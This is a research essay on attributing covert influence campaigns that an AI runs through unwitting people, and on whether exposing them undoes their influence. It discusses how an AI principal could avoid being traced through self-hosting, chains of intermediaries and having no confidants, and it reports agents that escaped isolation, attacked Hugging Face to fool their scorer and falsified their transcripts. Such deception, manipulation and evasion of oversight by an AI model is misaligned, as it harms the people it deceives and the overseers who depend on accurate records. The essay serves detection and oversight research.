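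"Delve" was the clearest case. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing the word was about 44 per cent higher than the estimate. It later fell to 15 per cent below the estimate, around the time people were learning to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words common in AI writing, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated.

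Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. A consultant who spends weeks taking instructions from an AI might therefore pick up some of its vocabulary even if he writes every sentence himself.

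None of this can attribute a single message to AI. If 144 podcasts contain "delve" and 100 would have contained it anyway, the odds are better than two to one that the word in any one of those episodes has nothing to do with ChatGPT. Speakers in the other 44 may have learned it from a chatbot, or from a colleague who had, but they were speaking for themselves. An investigator who heard "delve" in the director's speech would learn almost nothing about who had briefed her. As such words spread, human vocabulary also becomes more like that of AI text, which makes the two harder for detectors to tell apart.

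### Words from a person, ideas from an AI

Schnell gives the example of a writer who accepts an outline from an AI but writes every sentence herself. He argues that the finished text contains no full record of how she produced it, and that "AI-written" has no clear meaning until someone decides which part of the process matters. In the terms used here, her text has no AI authorship, though it may have AI direction. A detector would be correct to classify her text as human, and would also have been correct to classify the original research by Dark Clark's employees that way.

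Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, for this kind of case. It reduces a document to an ordered outline of its points, which removes most of the original wording, and then checks whether the points are typical of an AI. In one test, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 short stories from outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, without seeing the AI's own text. The table compares the percentage of texts that Pangram and IdeaLens flagged as AI in this test and three others.

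| Whose ideas and whose words | Pangram | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human words (web pages from before ChatGPT) | 0 | 0.01 |
| AI ideas, AI words (the original stories) | 100 | 96 |
| Human ideas, AI words (texts from full human outlines) | 92 | 7 |
| AI ideas, human words (the 50 rewritten stories) | 8 | 68 |

The last row reports the closest existing test of a case like the director's speech. Pangram found almost nothing, which fits premise 2. But by the data processing inequality, an outline cannot contain more information about the source than the story it summarises, so the evidence IdeaLens found in the outlines must also have been in the human-written stories, where Pangram missed it. Desai and colleagues later showed the same 50 stories to general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98 per cent of the stories and the prose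 as human in all of them. Other leading commercial models recognised the ideas as an AI's in 30 to 80 per cent.

Speeches would probably be harder to classify. The writers followed a detailed plan for a made-up story, and the stories that IdeaLens missed were generally those to which they had added events or details of their own. A director would likewise add local facts and examples from her own work. The amount of detail in the briefing should also matter. When Rajendhran and colleagues had an AI write from human plans, IdeaLens's classifications shifted most sharply towards "human" at the point where the plans began to specify content. By analogy, a briefing that lists every argument should leave a clearer trace than an email asking someone to oppose the rule.

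Premise 2 probably fails if the director reads out the AI's draft with a few changes. It holds completely if the AI chose only the aim and the messenger, because neither choice has to leave a mark on her words or arguments. A speech she writes from a detailed AI briefing falls between these cases. As premise 2 requires, the AI did not write the speech, but the speech may still contain evidence of the AI's ideas, and the 2026 results suggest that such evidence is easier to find than most people assumed.

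Finding AI ideas or AI prose would still not be enough for attribution, because so many people now use AI for their own purposes. In August 2026 Pangram classified an opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied, and his editor defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens also classified the ideas in the piece as an AI's, though Rajendhran and colleagues stress that such a prediction is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. An unwitting recruit who repeated an AI's case could produce the same test results as an investor who used a chatbot to argue his own.

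A text may be more useful for identifying a person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of conference papers, and it named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them without searching the web. If the consultant had written the director's speech and had published a lot under his own name, a model might recognise his style or his arguments. It would probably fail if he had published little. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named fewer than 2 per cent of the writers it rated as completely unfamiliar. A correct answer would identify only the consultant, and investigators would need evidence from outside the speech to find out who had hired him.

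## Tracing the principal through money, contacts and records

An investigator who learns nothing from the director's words can still ask who briefed her, who paid the consultant and which accounts they used. According to premise 3, none of this leads back to the AI. An investigator can show otherwise only if somebody has kept a record and somebody who can read it has a reason to look.

### Who holds the evidence

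*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence by type. Technical evidence consists of the traces an operator leaves in digital systems, such as IP addresses. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operator works, for example when its accounts post and whose messages they share. Contextual evidence covers the content of the messages, the political situation and who stands to gain. Content evidence is therefore one part of contextual evidence, while relational evidence is mostly technical or behavioural.

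The table, a shortened version of their framework, sets out who can see what.

| Who holds it | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (open sources) | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Posting times, sharing, networks of followers | Content, language, political setting, who benefits |
| Platforms and security companies | Data from their own systems, such as how and where someone created an account | The same, plus activity in closed groups and private accounts | The same, plus earlier operations with suspected links |
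| Intelligence services | Intercepted signals, platform data obtained by warrant | The same, plus informants, private communications and financial trails | The same, plus secret political assessments |

The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment. Before naming anyone, investigators consider whether the accusation is proportionate and whether it could lead to a libel suit or diplomatic trouble.

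The strongest attributions rest on technical evidence that outsiders rarely see. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to someone else's. Excluding state media, which are open about their owner, researchers who used only open sources made 10 per cent of the attributions. Platforms usually announce a conclusion without releasing the data. In one case, Graphika's analysts had too little evidence to confirm a platform's finding that Russian military intelligence was responsible.

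Many attributions also fail to identify the principal. Most platform takedowns name proxies rather than governments, and those that implicate a government often use phrases such as "individuals associated with". The Internet Research Agency probably acted on behalf of the Russian state, but the state did not own it, which allowed President Vladimir Putin to distance himself from the agency. Investigators in the data-centre story might similarly identify the consultant's client, a company with a website and a bank account, but not who or what was running it.

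### More people, more records

When an AI hides behind people it hires, each person can remove evidence from the content but, as in the state campaigns, also adds records of contacts, instructions and pay.

Using more people makes an AI easier to trace through records if it hires each of them directly, but harder to trace if each person hires the next. Suppose an investigator has a 30 per cent chance of getting from any one person to whoever hired them. If the AI hires three consultants directly, the investigator has about a 66 per cent chance of reaching it through at least one of them. If it hires one consultant, who hires a second, who hires a third, an investigator who starts with the third has to succeed three times in a row, which has a less than 3 per cent chance of happening. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, since a court order that opens one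 company's books often helps with the next.

At Peace Data, many freelancers dealt with the same invented editors. The alleged payments to Tenet Media instead passed through a series of shell companies. Prosecutors still traced the payments, but they can compel banks to hand over records, a power most researchers lack.

### Paid messengers who copy and paste

On 11 December 2012, less than ten days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition politician found an agent of the country's National Intelligence Service (NIS) working in an off-site office. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files. Prosecutors still recovered lists of the Twitter accounts that she and her colleagues had used to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye.

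*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) used these lists to study how an astroturfing campaign behaves. In astroturfing, participants in a centrally organised campaign pose as ordinary citizens acting independently. Researchers usually have to guess which accounts belong to such a campaign, but here court records identified them, and 702 of the accounts appeared in the team's archive of Korean tweets.

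Keller and colleagues explain their findings with an idea from economics. An employer cannot easily see how hard an employee is working, so the employee does whatever the employer can check. NIS agents had to report how many tweets they sent and how many followers they gained. Supervisors could count tweets quickly but would have needed much longer to judge whether each account read like a different person. So the agents pasted the same messages into several accounts. Of roughly 100,000 original tweets, about 45,000 appeared on more than one account, and more than half of these repeats went out in the same second. The accounts were busiest during office hours and quieter at weekends, when ordinary users posted most.

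The researchers then searched for other accounts that mostly retweeted known NIS accounts, posted the same text as a known account within a minute, or repeatedly retweeted the same messages at the same moment. They found 834 more suspects. The NIS had hurriedly shut down its accounts after they were discovered, and fewer than 10 per cent of the suspects were still active when the researchers checked, compared with about 40 per cent of a random sample. This is good supporting evidence that the NIS ran the additional accounts, though no court has confirmed who did.

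Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested whether the method works elsewhere. They examined 33 large campaigns, nearly all of them exposed by Twitter. They counted an account as detected if it had posted the same message within a minute of another account in the campaign, or had repeatedly retweeted the same messages within a minute of another account. On average this caught 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts. In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign it caught more than 80 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of comparable American users. Participants in a genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination looked like ordinary users, although they openly coordinated to some extent.

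The 74 per cent figure may be too high. Twitter does not disclose how it found the campaigns, and if it looked for similar behaviour, the researchers were partly rediscovering its results. To guard against this, they included the South Korean case, in which prosecutors had found the accounts on agents' computers. They also left out campaigns with fewer than 50,000 tweets.

Evidence of coordination links accounts to one another, but investigators need other evidence to link them to a principal. In South Korea, a politician had gone to an office and prosecutors had read the agents' emails before anyone analysed the tweets. The analysis showed that the campaign was larger than previously known, but by itself it would have revealed only a group of suspicious accounts with an unknown owner.

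It would reveal nothing about the director, who gives only one speech. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), a summary of the researchers' own work, warns that looking at accounts one at a time may not reveal much. Motivation matters too. If people copy and paste because they care only about being paid, those who believe in the cause should do it less. Ten directors who sincerely opposed the data-centre rule and wrote their own speeches over several weeks would look like a grassroots movement, and they would be one except for the hidden briefing.

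AI agents could also weaken the method. A person who runs 50 accounts has a reason to save effort, but a language model can write 50 different posts almost as easily as one. In 2019 Keller and colleagues noted that Russia and China still employed many people for this work, which suggested that convincing bots did not exist or were hard to program. The autonomous Iranian and Chinese campaigns reported in 2026 suggest that this is no longer true. Keller and colleagues also argued that even perfect bots may act together in suspicious ways because someone controls them centrally. This may still be true of which topics they choose and when they start and stop. But the campaigns in the 2022 study had all come to light by February 2021, so its detection rate may not apply to accounts run by current models.

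### How long people keep a secret

Witting intermediaries can simply name the principal. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, amended a formula that he had published earlier that year for the chance that a conspiracy fails because someone inside it gives it away. If the number of conspirators stays constant, the chance of failure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the probability that each of them will reveal it in a given year. (1 − p)^N is the chance that they all keep quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person reveals it. The exponential converts this yearly risk into a probability for the whole period.

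With p at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, ten witting people have a yearly risk of 0.004 per cent, and L over ten years is about 0.04 per cent. For 1,000 people, the yearly risk is about 0.4 per cent and the ten-year risk about 4 per cent. When the risk is this small, L is roughly N × p × t, so a hundred times as many people means about a hundred times the risk.

The correction concerned groups whose size changes, for instance because members die, and did not affect the formula for a constant group. For a single event known to people with an average age of 40, Grimes estimated that the ten-year risk passes 5 per cent at about 1,328 participants.

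The weak part of the model is p, the yearly risk that any one person leaks. Grimes estimated it from known scandals, so his sample leaves out secrets that held, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also depends on how many people are assumed to have known about each scandal. A generous count pushes it down, because one leak among 30,000 people implies a much lower individual risk than one leak among 30. On the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016), in *Reader Comments*, attacked the mathematics, and one comment called the values put into the model "completely unsupportable". The result depends almost entirely on those values. If p were 1 per cent a year, ten people would have about a 62 per cent chance of failing within ten years instead of 0.04 per cent. The formula is useful for comparing small groups with large ones, but it does little to predict whether any particular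 group will keep its secret.

Grimes's formula also covers only leaks from inside, whether deliberate or accidental, as Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) explains. It leaves out every other route to discovery, such as a politician who turns up at a secret service's office or a company that reads what its customers type.

Unwitting people do not count towards N, because they cannot confess to working for an AI if they do not know that they did. If the consultant believes he works for a trade association, he can show reporters every email and invoice, and this evidence will lead them to the association. That could seriously damage the campaign, since reporters may discover that the association has no members or that its director does not exist.

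An AI principal could share its secret with fewer people than any state could. The KGB's AIDS campaign needed officers who knew the KGB was behind it, and one of their telegrams eventually reached historians. An AI acting on its own might have no human confidants. The formula would then give a zero chance of a leak over any period, because N is zero, and investigators would have to find the AI through its records.

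### What an AI leaves behind

An AI system runs on somebody's computers. To hire the consultant, it also needs money and at least one account to contact him from. If it runs on a commercial service, the company that provides the model can log its inputs and outputs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates how much a provider can see. It covers people who misused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, but a provider would have a similar view of an AI that pursued its own aims. In one case, suspected Russian spies had automated much of their hacking with Claude. A victim might have seen only one fraudulent email, but Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the operators had targeted or planned to target, along with one operator's online name. It could also see that the human mostly stepped in to adjust the instructions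 behind the automated work. In the data-centre story, similar records could establish whether a person had told the AI to oppose the rule or the AI had chosen that aim itself.

Provider logs can still point to the wrong party. In another case, criminals stole a key that lets software use an AI model and bills the key's owner, and they used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Anyone who looked only at the customer's name would have blamed the key's owner, who was a victim. Investigators may also need outside evidence to interpret the logs. Anthropic described its attribution of the spying case as consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group.

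An operation's sophistication used to help show who was responsible, because one that needed many experts probably had a state behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign, since individual criminals using AI have run campaigns that would recently have required a skilled team. By the same reasoning, unusual sophistication in an influence campaign would be poor evidence that an AI was running it for its own purposes.

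A self-hosted model, which runs on hardware that its operator owns or rents, may leave no provider logs. The operators of the Iranian and Chinese campaigns reportedly used freely available models of this kind. A company that rents out computers would know who paid for them but might have no record of what the model wrote. The operator would control any logs on the machine, unless the AI had taken it over, in which case the AI would control them.

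Self-hosting does not remove the records held by the consultant's bank and email provider, which an investigator could follow to a payment and an account. But without logs, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the account belonged to an AI acting through people or to a person using AI.

### What nearly complete logs allow

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

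Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

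With this material they could trace instructions through intermediaries. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Historians have spent decades trying to establish similar links between the KGB, the Stasi and Jakob Segal.

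The transcripts also contained evidence of motive. The agents wanted a way to fool the program that scored their tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. Payments and contact lists could not have shown this. When the principal is an AI, such evidence might be the only way to tell whether it chose its own aim or was carrying out a user's instructions badly.

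The agents, however, had tried to falsify their own records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked out how to make the transcripts show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsifications. All those the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that successful enough tampering might not be detectable from a transcript.

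There was also too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that about 5 per cent of the attackers also ran on. They could not rule out that it had misled them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report, though METR says the report mentions every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

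The investigators in this case knew which company's logs to read, and the company gave them access. But the regulator in the data-centre story suspects nobody, and a provider with millions of customers has no particular reason to connect one conversation with her decision. Premise 3 is therefore probably false as stated for an AI on a commercial service, because records lead back to it, even if nobody checks them. The premise is more plausible for a self-hosted AI that uses one or two unwitting people and pays them through a company that looks real.

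### Campaigns that nobody found

Almost everything known about tracing comes from campaigns that investigators traced successfully, which makes records look more reliable than they are. Suppose that half of 200 campaigns leave a money trail, and that investigators expose 80 of the 100 that leave one but only five of the others. They would find a money trail in 80 of the 85 exposed campaigns, or 94 per cent, although only half of all the campaigns left one.

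The known cases are also skewed towards actors that investigators already know. Russian actors accounted for more than 40 per cent of the public attributions in Pamment and Smith's sample. Pamment and Smith warn against treating this share as a measure of the overall threat. Investigators know Russian methods well, have legal precedents for naming Russia and make it a priority. They have no comparable knowledge of an AI principal. If one ran a campaign that resembled earlier Russian operations, investigators could easily attribute it to Russia.

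### Accusing the wrong principal

Investigators often ask who benefits. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024), which draws on Pamment and Smith's framework, uses behavioural and contextual evidence together to help answer that question. But Pamment and Smith caution that the answer can mislead, because operators can design a campaign to look like somebody else's. Technical evidence can mislead too. Researchers who can see only a user's IP address may place the user in the wrong country, because commercial services that disguise an address are widely available.

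Sincere people may also come under suspicion. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that a hostile actor had created to inspire a demonstration. Hundreds of real people had already signed up to take part. They already cared about the issue, and treating them as part of the operation would have been wrong. Others might allege AI involvement because it suits them. A company caught running a secret campaign might prefer to say that its software had acted alone, and the director's opponents might call her an AI's mouthpiece to avoid answering her arguments.

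As with text detectors, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if AI-run campaigns were rare enough. Suppose that AI systems direct one influence campaign in 1,000, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 campaigns, 100 are AI-run, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 that people run. The share of flagged campaigns that are really AI-run is

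90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 per cent. For each correct accusation there would be about 55 false ones.

Nobody knows the true share of AI-run campaigns, and it greatly affects how often a flag is correct. If the share were one in ten, a flag from the same test would be correct about two times in three. More evidence also helps. Under the original assumptions, a campaign flagged by two independent tests of this quality would have about a 24 per cent chance of being AI-run, and one flagged by three about 85 per cent.

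These improvements depend on the tests being independent. A bank record, a provider's log and a witness might be nearly independent. But 26 of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed relied on someone else's attribution, often from a platform that had not published its data. If three such reports blamed an AI because of one company's announcement, the chance that they were right would still be 1.8 per cent.

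## Whether exposure undoes the influence

Under assumption 5, the investigators would undo the AI's influence if they traced the consultant's fees to the AI, published the logs and accused nobody else. But people can undo influence by changing a belief, by no longer trusting a source, or by taking back a decision, an office or a resource, and they can do any of these without the others.

In the data-centre story, the regulator might read a better study and decide that the director was wrong about the rule. She could still think the director honest, and the rule would stay repealed until someone completed the long process of passing it again. Or she might learn about the secret money and refuse to meet the director again, but still find the arguments sound because she had checked them herself. Or a court might restore the rule because the regulator had skipped a compulsory hearing, and she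 might still agree with the director and take her calls.

If the AI only wanted the rule dropped, only the court's decision would hurt it. Lost trust would also matter if the AI planned to use the director again. Most experiments on disclosure measure beliefs, which are the easiest of the three to measure in a survey but often matter least to a principal that already has what it wanted.

### Labels that people see with the message

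For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100, read the message supporting it and rate their support again. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

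The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved about one point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The study was large enough to make it unlikely that the AI label reduced the effect by more than about three points. But the label described the AI as an expert, and no participant learned that it had an aim of its own or had hidden anything, both of which were true of the AI in the data-centre story.

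However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. It also cites one in which people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use and share its advice. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what researchers measured, since people can rate an argument lower because of its source and still be persuaded by it.

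Telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its influence more than telling them that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

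The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards. The regulator, by contrast, thought she was listening to an independent citizen, so exposure would reveal to her both that an AI was involved and what its aim was. But about half of the chatbot's effect remained even when participants had read a full account of its purpose before the conversation began.

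Labels that name a foreign government can also work if people notice them. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two experiments with videos from the Russian broadcaster RT. The larger one had 1,275 participants and used a video claiming that elite American media were inventing stories about Russian interference. People who watched it without a label trusted outlets such as CNN and NBC about 5 per cent less than people who watched a video about birdwatching. YouTube's label, a box below the video stating that the Russian government funds RT, seemed to reduce this loss of trust, and the same words inside the video frame seemed to remove it.

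About 71 per cent of participants noticed the label in the frame, compared with 51 per cent for the one below it. An earlier, pale grey version of YouTube's label did not make viewers more likely to know who funded RT. The effects on trust were small. The loss of trust was statistically significant without a label and just short of significance with YouTube's. Such a small difference is weak evidence that YouTube's label had an effect.

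Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, studied a case closer to that of a hidden principal, because they labelled posts by pseudonymous users rather than by a known state broadcaster. In October 2020 they showed 1,483 Americans a meme that accused the opposing party of voter fraud or voter suppression. Some also saw an alert beside it saying the account belonged to the Russian government. Among people who preferred Twitter, the alert made Democrats 23 per cent less likely to call the claim true and Republicans 8 per cent less likely. Among those who preferred Facebook, it reduced Democrats' belief by about 19 per cent and had no significant effect on Republicans.

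The researchers suggest that Republican Facebook users might respond more to an alert naming China or Iran. If so, attribution would work only to the extent that people dislike whoever it names. Reactions to an alert naming an AI as the principal could vary at least as much, because some people would be alarmed and others, like the users who campaigned to save GPT-4o, might think better of the message.

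In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) also studied RT and found that telling people about its Russian funding had little effect. They argue that foreign propaganda shapes beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home, which may help explain why their result differs from the others. People who learn that a source is unreliable can rely on their own experience when the subject is their own country, but they may have nothing else to rely on when the subject is America's role in the world.

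Labels may do more to stop people passing a message on. The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* reports that after Facebook began labelling Chinese and Russian state-controlled pages in June 2020, users shared labelled posts 34 per cent less than before and liked them 46 per cent less. This compares one period with another, so some of the fall may have other causes. People who decline to share a post may also still believe it.

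### Learning the source afterwards

In all of these experiments, people could see the label before or beside the message, so they could discount the message as they read it. The regulator would learn about the AI only after she had heard the speech, agreed with it and acted.

Psychologists have known for decades that a correction does not fully cancel the information it corrects. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had actually been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint when asked to explain details such as the thick smoke. This "continued influence effect" was weaker when the correction came with another explanation of the fire, such as signs of arson.

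Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of the effect in 2020 and found that, on average, corrections left a small part of the misinformation's influence in place. More of it remained when the misinformation had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when the correction came late. Laundering a message gives it a credible source and repeats it often, and the time needed to trace the source delays the correction. All three conditions applied to the story that the US Army created AIDS, which persisted even after the Russian intelligence service's own admission.

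Exposing a hidden principal should normally change beliefs less than a correction does, because it does not show that a claim was false. The regulator would learn who wanted her to hear about the rule's cost to local businesses, but the figures would be as accurate as before.

People also come up with their own reasons for what they were led to believe, and exposing the influence does not remove those reasons. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had students try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They gave the students scores, then revealed that they had made the scores up. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low ones did. One likely explanation is that the students with high scores had already thought of reasons why they would be good at the task, and those reasons still seemed true.

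The effect of exposure may also wear off. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. In the sleeper effect, a message gains influence over time because people remember the argument but stop connecting it with their reason for distrusting it. Several later researchers failed to reproduce the effect. A 2004 review by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it occurs under certain conditions, and that it is stronger when people learn the reason for distrust after the message, as they nearly always do in a public exposure.

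Few experiments have told people about an AI's persuasion after it had worked. In the most informative one, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and instructed some of the chatbots to persuade people to choose one of these. In the main version, 61 per cent of people who used a chatbot with these instructions chose a sponsored book, compared with 22 per cent of those who used the search page. Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. After they had decided, the researchers told them which books had been promoted and let them decide again.

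Before this revelation, between 30 and 39 per cent of participants chose to keep their book, depending on the condition. Afterwards the share fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep their book gave it up. This understates the reaction, because many of them had not picked a sponsored book and had little to regret. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, and they had been as keen as everyone else to keep their books, about a quarter of those who had wanted to keep a sponsored book gave it up. Most of the influence still survived. Being able to choose again does not explain the fall, because the share fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, and that could have been due to chance.

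*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Participants used a chatbot that secretly adapted to signals from their bodies, and they learned of this halfway through the session. From then on they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but it changed their attitudes about as much as before. Everyone received the disclosure at the same point, so tiredness or familiarity could have lowered the ratings instead.

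Nobody appears to have tested the case that matters most here, in which a speaker changes a listener's mind and the listener later learns that an AI was behind the speaker. The nearest evidence comes from cases where a human, not an AI, was behind the speaker.

### The CIA's student and cultural groups

In 1967 Americans learned that the CIA had been secretly financing the National Student Association, a federation of college student governments, mainly so that it would compete with Soviet-backed student groups abroad. The money came through foundations, and only a few of the association's officers knew who was paying. One of its presidents, Philip Sherburne, confided in his fundraiser, Michael Wood, who took the story to the magazine *Ramparts*. The association admitted the connection that February. Reporters then used the foundations' names to find many other groups the CIA had paid.

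The government quickly withdrew the funding. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, and in March he accepted its recommendation that no federal agency should secretly fund American educational or voluntary organisations. The student association cut its ties with the CIA and survived, merging with another student group in 1978. The International Student Conference, a federation of national student unions that the association had helped lead, lost its main source of money and closed in 1969.

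The Congress for Cultural Freedom, founded in 1950 to rally intellectuals against communism, had offices and magazines in many countries. Most of the congress's writers did not know that its executive director, Michael Josselson, worked for the CIA. He left his post after this was exposed. Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode resigned as editors of *Encounter*, the best known of the magazines, because others had misled them about its funding. Their fellow editor Melvin Lasky stayed, and *Encounter* kept going until 1990. The congress renamed itself the International Association for Cultural Freedom, got new funding from the Ford Foundation, and lasted until 1979. Two scholarly journals that began with its support, *The China Quarterly* and *Minerva*, are still published.

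Exposure ended the secret funding and seriously damaged trust, but it is hard to find anyone who changed their mind about communism because of it. The French writer Raymond Aron, one of the congress's leading figures, had opposed communism before the congress existed and continued to oppose it afterwards. The CIA had mostly chosen people who already held views it liked, so exposure had few implanted beliefs to remove. Similarly, the civic group in the data-centre story already disliked the rule before the consultant called.

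Congress made a different choice about Radio Free Europe, a station broadcasting to Eastern Europe that the CIA had also financed in secret. After the CIA's role as principal became public, Congress decided that the work should continue and began funding it openly in the early 1970s. Assumption 5 fails in a case like this, because attribution changed how the station was funded but left its influence in place.

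By 1967 the CIA had also used both organisations for more than fifteen years. It lost some valuable channels but kept operating by other methods. An exposed AI could fare much worse, because the company running it might switch it off. That would stop its future campaigns but would not restore the data-centre rule.

### Sincere messengers and betrayed ones

People can abandon a chatbot's opinion without embarrassing anyone. But the director spoke publicly under her own name, and to retract her statement she would have to admit that somebody used her. She can also truthfully say that she opposed the rule before she had heard of the consultant. The regulator, too, would risk her reputation by reversing her decision, because that would show she had been taken in.

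The director's reasons also have to be judged on their merits. If she gave correct figures for the rule's costs, they remain correct whoever wanted the regulator to see them, and rejecting an argument only because of its origin is a well-known mistake in reasoning. But the origin still matters. The AI may have left out facts that point the other way, which the regulator should now look for. The regulator may also have treated the support of independent people as evidence in itself.

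Suppose five civic groups oppose the rule, and the regulator treats each group's opposition as doubling the odds that the rule is bad. If the groups reached their views independently, she should multiply the odds by 32. If all five simply repeated one briefing, she should multiply them by only 2. Real groups would fall somewhere in between, because each had a chance to reject the briefing and didn't. Exposure should therefore remove most of the evidential value of an apparent consensus, but little of the value of a single speech whose facts she can check.

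Secrecy can also make exposure more damaging than open advocacy would have been. Open lobbying against a rule is ordinary, and people who disagree can ignore it. But if a company hides behind a civic group, it deceives both the group's director and the regulator, who then have a personal reason to retaliate once they find out. Spender and Kermode resigned from a magazine they had helped to run, and Peace Data's freelancers talked to the press.

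Experiments give this idea mixed support. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's instructions, participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The plain AI label did not have these effects. However, participants' anger hardly rose, and the researchers revealed the purpose, the method and the order to conceal all at once, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

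The e-book study compares hidden and disclosed influence more directly, and its results suggest that discovering deception doesn't make people more likely to reverse their choice. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, some chatbots were told to hide their intentions, while others promoted books with a clear "Sponsored" label after an explicit warning. When the researchers revealed everything at the end, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in both groups.

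The study's stakes, an e-book worth about a dollar, were far lower than those of a public humiliation, and the participants had no relationship with the chatbot to betray. Betrayal probably matters more when people have put their names and careers behind a cause. But the Encounter editors who resigned did so in protest at the people who had deceived them, and they did not withdraw the essays they had published. A principal that provokes this kind of anger is likely to lose its intermediaries and perhaps its freedom to operate, but the anger is much less likely to change what the intermediaries think about data centres.

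### Undoing influence without finding its source

Premise 4 is that without attribution, the influence stays. For beliefs, this is often false. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded within five to ten months, even though nobody had exposed the influence.

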